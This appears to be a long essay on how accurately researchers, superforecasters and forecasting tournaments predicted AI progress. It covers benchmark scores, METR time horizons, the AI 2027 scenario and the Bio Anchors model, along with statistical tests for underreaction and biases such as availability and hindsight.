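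The researchers' largest error may turn out to be their forecast for mathematics. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. People have solved only one of these seven problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute named them in 2000. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI system had solved another, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. If it holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

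### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Most of the questions concern 2030 or later, but AI has already passed some of the forecasts.

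FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

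In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, one reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' 14% amounted to about two. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the problems AI models had solved.

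A forecast of time horizons also looks too low, though 2026 is not over. In a survey that opened in April 2026, when the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours and the public predicted 3. Less than three weeks later METR, which measures time horizons, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). This was already most of the increase that the experts had expected over eight months.

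Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July, according to Todd.

Another apparent miss may come from bad data. Todd writes that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, while the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the forecasters had seen a starting figure of 2% for November 2024, taken from an early version of an economics paper. They therefore expected the share to double. The economists later revised the 2% to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised figure, the share rose by only about 40%, and the forecasters expected too much growth from a starting point that was too low.

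Other forecasts were about right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and he finds none. The Forecasting Research Institute also made a good prediction about when AI would match superforecasters. It runs ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI systems and people using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. AI was improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in a little over a year. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* therefore forecast that AI would draw level in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Its later report, *AI models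 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, concludes that this has probably happened.

### Forecasts that were too high

The best evidence of overestimates comes from a tournament on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI in 2019, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. For each question, he found the percentile of the forecast at which the true answer fell. These percentiles were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100, as they should be if forecasters have no bias.

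Prieto separated the questions by subject and found that the forecasters tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies. When their forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. The true answer was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of their forecasts than between the 10th and the 50th.

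Prieto doubts that all of these measures matter equally. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than AI work. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of his questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about forecasts made since.

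In METR's 2025 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, both programmers and outside experts overestimated AI's usefulness. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and for each task METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%. The outside experts, who worked in economics and machine learning, had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

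Sixteen people working on familiar code are a small and unusual group, and AI tools improved quickly after the experiment. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, programmers returning from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, although the uncertainty range included no effect. METR thought the result was unreliable because many programmers now avoided tasks they might have to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it helped most. The original overestimate may therefore have been an error about timing, but it is still a reason not to treat high benchmark scores as proof that AI is equally useful at work.

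*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, contains some of the most detailed forecasts of fast progress. It describes how AI might take over programming and then become far more capable than people during 2027. In February 2026 two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025. They calculated how quickly each quantity was moving compared with the scenario and found that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18 in reality. They raised the figure to about 75% in July after getting more data, and Todd cites a later range of 70–90%.

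The scenario's accuracy varied a lot between topics. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs to fix, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. For time horizons, the authors had published an incorrect graph. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as their model should have shown.

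Todd describes *AI 2027* as its authors' single most likely course of events, which can be earlier than the date by which they thought the events had a 50% chance of happening. They could therefore expect reality to fall behind the scenario. But METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's effect on the speed of its own development about five months ahead of the scenario. METR's estimate was rough, and anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate was plausible.

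Forecasters in a 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, overestimated some results and underestimated others. They expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the forecasters expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of what those companies actually earned.

Older overestimates include the driverless cars that companies promised for around 2020 and Hinton's suggestion in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists.

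### How to count the errors

| Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2021: 57% on MMLU by June 2022 | 68% | Too low |
| Superforecasters, 2021: 13% on MATH by June 2022 | 50% | Too low |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | Too low |
| AI researchers, 2016: simple Python programs in about 2026 | 2021 | Too low |
| AI researchers, 2016: games and robotics | Slower than expected | Too high |
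| Metaculus, from 2019: computing power and research papers | Less growth than expected | Too high |
| LEAP experts, 2025: 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| LEAP experts, 2025: 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
| Programmers, 2025: AI cuts working time by 24% | 19% longer | Too high |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
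| *AI 2027*: overall pace of progress | About 65–75% of the scenario's | Too high |
| AI Digest survey: company revenue in 2025 | About twice the forecast | Too low |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025: AI matches superforecasters in late 2026 | Probably happened in 2026 | About right |

Adding up the errors in the last column would be misleading, because many of them have the same cause. A better language model often sets records in mathematics, programming and general knowledge at once, so anyone who failed to foresee that model will be wrong about all three.

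Statisticians have a formula for how much information such related errors contain. If there are *n* forecasts, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, they are worth about as much as this number of independent forecasts:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

When *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated and ten forecasts count as ten. They count as fewer than two when *r* is 0.5, and as one when *r* is 1.

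The tournament results are much less surprising if the four outcomes had a common cause. Suppose one person had given the superforecasters' four probabilities, 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If that person thought the outcomes were unrelated, they would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000. If they thought one burst of progress would produce all four, the chance would be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The same calculations for the experts give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. With a common cause, the superforecasters still look too pessimistic, but the evidence against the experts is weak.

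The errors came from more than one burst of progress, though. Superforecasters' benchmark forecasts were too low in 2021 and again in 2022, after they could have seen the first results. Forecasts by LEAP's experts were too low in 2025. The rounds involved some different people, who knew about different models, so each new round adds more evidence than another benchmark in the same round. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found no obvious common cause behind the largest errors, which covered computing power and economics as well as benchmarks.

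The choice of questions also matters, because researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current systems. The paper that introduced the MATH benchmark reported that scores rose very slowly as models grew, and suggested that substantial progress would require new methods. A forecaster who believed this had good reason to predict a low score.

When scores start low, forecasts also have more room to be too low than too high, because the record score on a benchmark cannot fall. When the best score on MATH was 7%, a forecast of 13% could be at most 6 points too high but up to 87 points too low. On SWE-bench Verified, where AI had already scored 72% when *AI 2027* came out, the forecasts were too high. Forecasters may be worse at predicting when a benchmark's scores will start rising quickly than at predicting how they will level out.

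People's scores on a test can also be a misleading guide to how hard it will be for AI. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, but a reader of the Planned Obsolescence essay pointed out that they had only an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. The reader thought many of the problems were routine. Forecasters who used the students' scores to judge how much reasoning the problems required may have underestimated how well AI would do.

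Publicity distorts the record further because forecasts that were nearly right get less attention. Steinhardt's errors of 2021 are much better known than his accurate forecasts of 2022. Bold predictions by famous people also attract attention when they fail. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four overestimated AI progress, including a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The fifth correctly predicted that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

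Someone who read only that website would conclude that AI usually disappoints, rather than exceeding expectations as the benchmarks alone would suggest. The fairest samples come from tournaments in which the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers and then report on all of them. Prieto's analysis comes closest to this, and he found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but not AI progress as a whole.

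## Whether past underestimates predict further ones

Forecasts of benchmark scores were too low in 2021, in 2022 and again in 2025. A forecaster who has learned all she can from past errors should not be able to predict the direction of the next one. If she thinks her forecast for next year is probably too low, she should raise it now until the outcome seems equally likely to fall above or below it. The expected-update rule imposes the same requirement on probabilities. Anyone who expects more surprises in the same direction therefore has to explain why forecasters would leave a predictable error uncorrected.

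Forecasters might change their minds too little when new evidence arrives. They might misjudge exponential growth, or assume a steady rate of growth when the rate is rising. Or they might suspect that their forecasts are too low but avoid higher ones to protect their reputations.

### Two tests for underreaction

A forecaster who underreacts to good news raises a forecast by less than the news warrants, and the outcome then tends to be higher still. In *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015), the economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko used this pattern to test professional forecasts of inflation and other economic quantities. They fitted the equation

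outcome − latest forecast = *a* + *b* × (latest forecast − previous forecast) + chance error

The left side is the forecast error, and the bracket on the right is the revision. If forecasters make full use of new evidence, their revisions don't predict their errors, and *b* is zero. A positive *b* means they underreact, and a negative *b* means they overreact.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the year-end scores on four benchmarks in January and revises the predictions in July. The numbers are invented.

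| Benchmark | January forecast | July forecast | December score | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 36 | 35 | −4 | −1 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 48 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 30 | 34 | 37 | +4 | +3 |
| D | 20 | 28 | 32 | +8 | +4 |

The line that best fits these points has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5. For every two points the forecaster revised a forecast in July, the score was on average one point further in the same direction, so the revisions should have been 50% larger. On benchmark A, the forecaster underreacted to bad news, so the forecast was too high.

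The constant *a* measures a different fault, which is steady bias. Someone whose forecasts are always 10 points too low, whatever they have just learned, has an *a* of 10 and a *b* of zero, and can correct the error by adding 10 points to each forecast. People who complain that experts keep underestimating AI often have this kind of bias in mind.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a *b* of about 1.2 for forecasts of American inflation, which implies that forecasters revised their forecasts less than half as much as they should have. But they used the average of many people's forecasts. If each forecaster has seen a different part of the evidence, the average can move too slowly even when each responds correctly to that part. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and colleagues found that individual forecasters often overreacted even where their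 average underreacted. So if the median forecast from a panel of AI experts changed too slowly, that would not show that the individual experts underreacted.

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin designed a test for probabilities in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). If a person's successive probabilities for an event are *p*₀, *p*₁ and so on up to *p*ₙ, they calculate

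movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁)²

uncertainty reduction = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) − *p*ₙ(1 − *p*ₙ)

If a person gives an event probability *p*, their uncertainty can be measured as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero when they are certain. The movement in their beliefs is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a rational person, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, because large changes of mind should come with a gain in knowledge. Someone who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again has a movement of 0.27, but their uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09. One such series may be bad luck. A person is overreacting if most of their series look like this, and underreacting if movement is usually smaller than the reduction in uncertainty.

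It is unclear whether anyone has run either test on forecasts of AI progress. The best-known studies, such as Prieto's analysis of the Metaculus tournament, mainly compare forecasts with outcomes and do not check whether earlier revisions predicted the errors. Metaculus keeps the history of its forecasts, so somebody could run this check. The results would be imprecise, though, because a hundred resolved questions may yield only a few independent errors.

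### Exponential growth

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed that people badly underestimate exponential growth. They gave people an index of pollution that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. At the same rate it would reach about 22,000. In their experiments it was not unusual for two-thirds of people to answer with less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

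Time horizons have grown in a similar way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fitted the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line. A person who extends the last few years by eye will probably guess too low and keep doing so, since instruction helped the people in the experiment so little.

This explains the public's errors better than the specialists'. Specialists who forecast time horizons usually plot them on a scale where exponential growth is a straight line, and calculate with doubling times. Their underestimates can still look larger than their overestimates. Suppose the longest time horizon is 5 hours and is equally likely to double every 3.5 months or every 7 months. After a year it will be about 54 hours or about 16. A forecast of 30 hours is roughly the same number of doublings from both, but it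 will be 24 hours too low in one case and 14 hours too high in the other. Even unbiased forecasters would therefore make larger underestimates than overestimates when errors are measured in hours, and the larger errors would get more attention.

### A rate of growth that rises

Even someone who understands exponential growth will guess too low if they assume the doubling time is constant when it is shrinking. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last column shows the doubling times calculated from those estimates.

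| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

METR's own calculations also give a shorter doubling time for recent years. On the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected a mistake that had made the horizons of recent models up to 20% too long, so the 89-day figure was probably somewhat too short.

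Lee warns that the latest acceleration might be a statistical artefact, because METR had few tasks hard enough to measure Opus 4.6. The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the acceleration harder to dismiss, because the progress from GPT-4 (4 minutes) to o1 (40 minutes) was mostly within that easier range, yet the doubling time became shorter after o1.

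The doubling times also seem fairly robust to errors in the scale's estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in these estimates, including those METR had to guess because nobody had finished the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error of plausible size would make them 2.3 times longer or shorter. ErnestScribbler did not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have hired better programmers for its harder tasks. If it did, the true doubling time could be different.

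Progress might keep speeding up if AI does a growing share of the work of developing AI. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, after four researchers spent 11 weeks inside the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The researchers used Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI ability and included unreleased models. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

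Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Growth may also slow again. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January figures, attributed part of the recent pace to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Once companies devote a large share of their computing power to it, they cannot keep multiplying that share, so the post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

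A rising rate also surprises only those who have not allowed for it. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. He thought this strange, because six weeks earlier Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. When other forecasters brought their dates forward in response to METR's report, he wrote in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that many were "fixing their failure to update previously". He was accusing them of having underreacted, though one episode cannot prove it. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, in which case they could overestimate progress next.

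### Reluctance to make bold forecasts

Professional caution could keep published forecasts low even if private expectations were accurate. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy one another, because a mistake does them less damage when others make it too. An AI researcher who predicts a revolution that doesn't arrive may look foolish for years, so it is safer to predict what colleagues predict.

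Cotra faced a mild form of this pressure. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over all the work of AI research by the end of the year. Several other forecasters, including some who generally expected faster progress than she did, told her this seemed a bit high. They may simply have had good arguments. A reader of Planned Obsolescence suspected that superforecasters had learned to defer to one another because the others were usually right, which would make their forecasts cluster even if none of them feared for their reputations.

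There is little evidence that reluctance causes the errors. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament earned rewards for accuracy, but their benchmark forecasts were still too low. Forecasters can also build careers on bold predictions. *AI 2027* became famous for predicting that AI would far surpass people within about two years, and a more cautious scenario would probably have had fewer readers.

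### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra forecast AI progress professionally for years before she joined METR, and her notes on one failed forecast help explain why it failed. In March, she revisited the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She had made it on 14 January, when the longest 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. She expected the longest horizon to be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40.

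The calculation behind such a forecast is

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(time elapsed ÷ doubling time)

The choice of doubling time makes a large difference:

| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, and raised the result to 24 in case the recent trend was faster. According to her notes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she took the 118-day trend quite seriously but did not calculate where it led. It would have given 43 hours, above the 40 hours she gave only a 20% chance of exceeding. She also left out a month of growth by counting Opus 4.5's five hours from January, although the model had come out in late November.

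Her rule of thumb was itself exponential, so misjudging exponential growth played at most a small part in her error. She underestimated the rate because she was used to an older, slower one and adjusted only slightly when newer evidence pointed to a faster one. That resembles underreaction, although one forecast is not enough to distinguish it from an ordinary mistake.

In February METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated a time horizon of 14.5 hours, which it soon corrected to about 12. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and even with the 3.5-month doubling time, the expected horizon by then was only about 9 hours. But METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end was about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement alone could hardly show that the horizon had grown at all. Cotra relied more on the individual results. Of the 19 tasks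 that METR thought would take a person more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once in six attempts and four every time.

She now guessed that AI would reach more than 100 hours on such tasks by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

### Why METR's tasks ran out

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original estimates had taken people 8 hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because METR hires skilled people to do them. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 19 longest tasks and had estimated the times for the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours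 were unreliable.

Very long tasks may also differ in kind from shorter ones. Cotra pointed out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before, while a month-long software project already has parts that a team can work on at the same time. If most long projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks, an AI system that could reliably do two weeks' work might make progress on a project of any size. She doubted that this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team instead of one person.

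METR published a new set of tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that AI abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

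Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's index of ability to estimate that the best available models had a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours in the autumn of 2026. If that is roughly right, Cotra's figure of 24 hours was too low, and the 118-day trend, which gave 43 hours by the end of the year, was close. But Todd inferred the 30 to 40 hours from the past relationship between the index and time horizons, which may not hold beyond the range that METR could measure.

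### The biological-anchors model

Cotra had underestimated AI progress before. In 2020 she published a report on when AI would reach human level. Her model estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when that much would be available. It became known as Bio Anchors because it based the first estimate on biological comparisons, such as the computation in a human brain. Its central estimate for human-level AI was in the 2050s.

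In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander uses a 2025 assessment by John Crox to work out where Cotra's model went wrong. The crucial quantity was *effective compute*, the amount of computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, as did Tom Davidson in a 2023 revision of her model. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, because the amount of computation grew 3.6-fold and the methods became 3 times as efficient.

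Their forecasts of companies' spending on AI and of the price of computation were close. They expected efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but it improved by 200%. That error accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth on a logarithmic scale. A smaller part came from training runs getting longer, which they had not included.

Small differences in annual growth become large when compounded over many years. Alexander writes that Bio Anchors required about a trillion-fold increase in effective compute. This would take about 22 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

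Cotra warned in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency improvement of about 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought researchers could improve results on a narrow benchmark more easily than they could make progress towards human-level AI. Later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where simple improvements remain to be made, than on easy ones, so her choice of a slower rate made the forecast worse.

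Human-level AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say how wrong the forecast of the 2050s was. But the growth figures can already be checked, and they point to a mistake about one input more than a general tendency to underestimate progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had criticised the model for using single values for such inputs instead of ranges. A wide range for algorithmic progress would have shown how much the forecast depended on it. The published model gave less than a 10% chance that human-level AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now consider most likely.

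### Errors in the other direction

Steinhardt corrected his forecasts within a year of a large error, which would be hard for a forecaster who always underreacted. His 2022 forecasts for MATH and MMLU had small errors in opposite directions, as one would expect from someone who had made full use of the evidence. Steinhardt also thought machine-learning researchers forecast the same benchmarks reasonably well in the late-2022 tournament.

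AI progress was slower than Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought it might be, and then faster than he expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have led to an 8-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Progress that year was about 50% faster than the historical trend, but without the large jump he had thought possible. For 2026 he expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz, while METR's estimate for Anthropic was nearly 2.

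Opinion on *AI 2027* has changed direction in a similar way. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) is a forum discussion from the week of GPT-5's release. One commenter saw the model's 25-minute horizon at an 80% success rate as strong evidence against the scenario's accelerating curve, which reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. He could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year, and none did. But the following spring, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos, more than seven times GPT-5's figure.

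Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, also moved their dates later before moving them earlier. In December 2025 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model had. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland moved his median date for an AI system better than any human at AI research from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration in benchmark trends that followed. According to Mother Jones, he wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would probably happen "in 2027 after all".

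In 2020, the typical Metaculus forecast put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By early 2025 the forecast date was about 2031, and in July 2026 it was October 2032. The date moved a little over a year later in nearly a year and a half, so the expected wait hardly changed over that period. If forecasters knew that they always guessed too late, their dates would have kept moving earlier.

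Naam argues that even accurate extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal research, he calculates that the companies' AI agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend implies the same success rate on tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR expects some difference, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work is messier and the people who do it know the background. Naam thinks this could explain a factor of about ten, but not the whole gap.

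AI performance on real work has improved quickly from this lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update to its earlier figures, reports that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A forecaster could therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks, overestimate progress on the work those benchmarks represent, and be roughly right about the direction of both.

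### Expecting surprise or extrapolating better

Cotra concluded that she should have extrapolated from the previous year alone, not the previous seven. A rough check on 2025 gives her some support. In December 2024 the longest horizon in Lee's list was o1's 40 minutes. The long-run doubling time of 212 days would have predicted about 2.2 hours a year later, and the doubling time of about 185 days that Greenblatt gives for 2024 would have predicted 2.6. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 5 hours, so the rule would have improved the forecast slightly but still left it at about half the true figure. For 2026 the same rule gave 54 hours, which looks somewhat too high if Todd's estimate is right. A single year contains few models and some noisy measurements, so forecasters who follow it closely may overreact.

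In the 2022 tournament, simple extrapolation did at least as well as individual forecasters, which is another reason to start with the trend rather than a feeling that something surprising will happen. A forecaster can't get a number from the advice "expect to be surprised". If forecasters have good reason to think their forecasts are too low by a certain amount, they should raise them by that amount, and the higher results would then no longer be surprising. If they don't know the direction of the error, they should widen the range on both sides.

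Cotra could have done both by giving equal weight to her three doubling times. Her median would then have been 43 hours instead of 24, with a one-in-three chance of a figure around 16. This would still have left out the possibility of progress departing from all three trends. Alexander finds two such breaks in the history of AI. Training computation began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to grow faster around 2024, when companies started letting models use more computation to reason before answering. A forecaster can reserve some probability for another break, toward faster or slower progress, but two examples are too few to show how much.

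## Whether surprise reflects attention and hype

Few people who say AI surprised them wrote a forecast beforehand, so nobody can check what most of them expected. Sceptics explain the surprise by arguing that AI was improving all along and people noticed only when a product launch put it in the news.

### Availability and hindsight

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Afterwards, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly thought the sex with the famous names had more names on the list.

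News coverage may distort judgement in the same way. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979) that two American newspapers reported heavily on murders and accidents and very little on disease. People's estimates of deaths from each cause were wrong in the same direction. Similarly, someone who reads about AI every day for a month, after years of hearing nothing, may think most of the progress happened in that month.

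People also misremember what they expected. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When the students later tried to recall their answers, they tended to overestimate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1975).

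This hindsight bias makes testimony about past expectations unreliable, but it doesn't favour the sceptics. It leads people to think they saw an event coming, so it should reduce the number who say AI surprised them. Very surprising events may have the opposite effect. David Mazursky and Chezy Ofir found in *I Could Never Have Expected It to Happen* (1990) that people sometimes remember such events as having seemed even less likely than they had at the time. If both results hold, people would remember small surprises as smaller than they were and large ones, such as Hofstadter's, as larger.

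### ChatGPT and the model behind it

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022 and gained a million users in five days. Journalists called it "breathtaking" and "astounding", according to Planned Obsolescence. But the chatbot used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which the research organisation Epoch AI dates to March 2022. Programmers could use GPT-3.5 in their own software more than eight months before most people heard of it.

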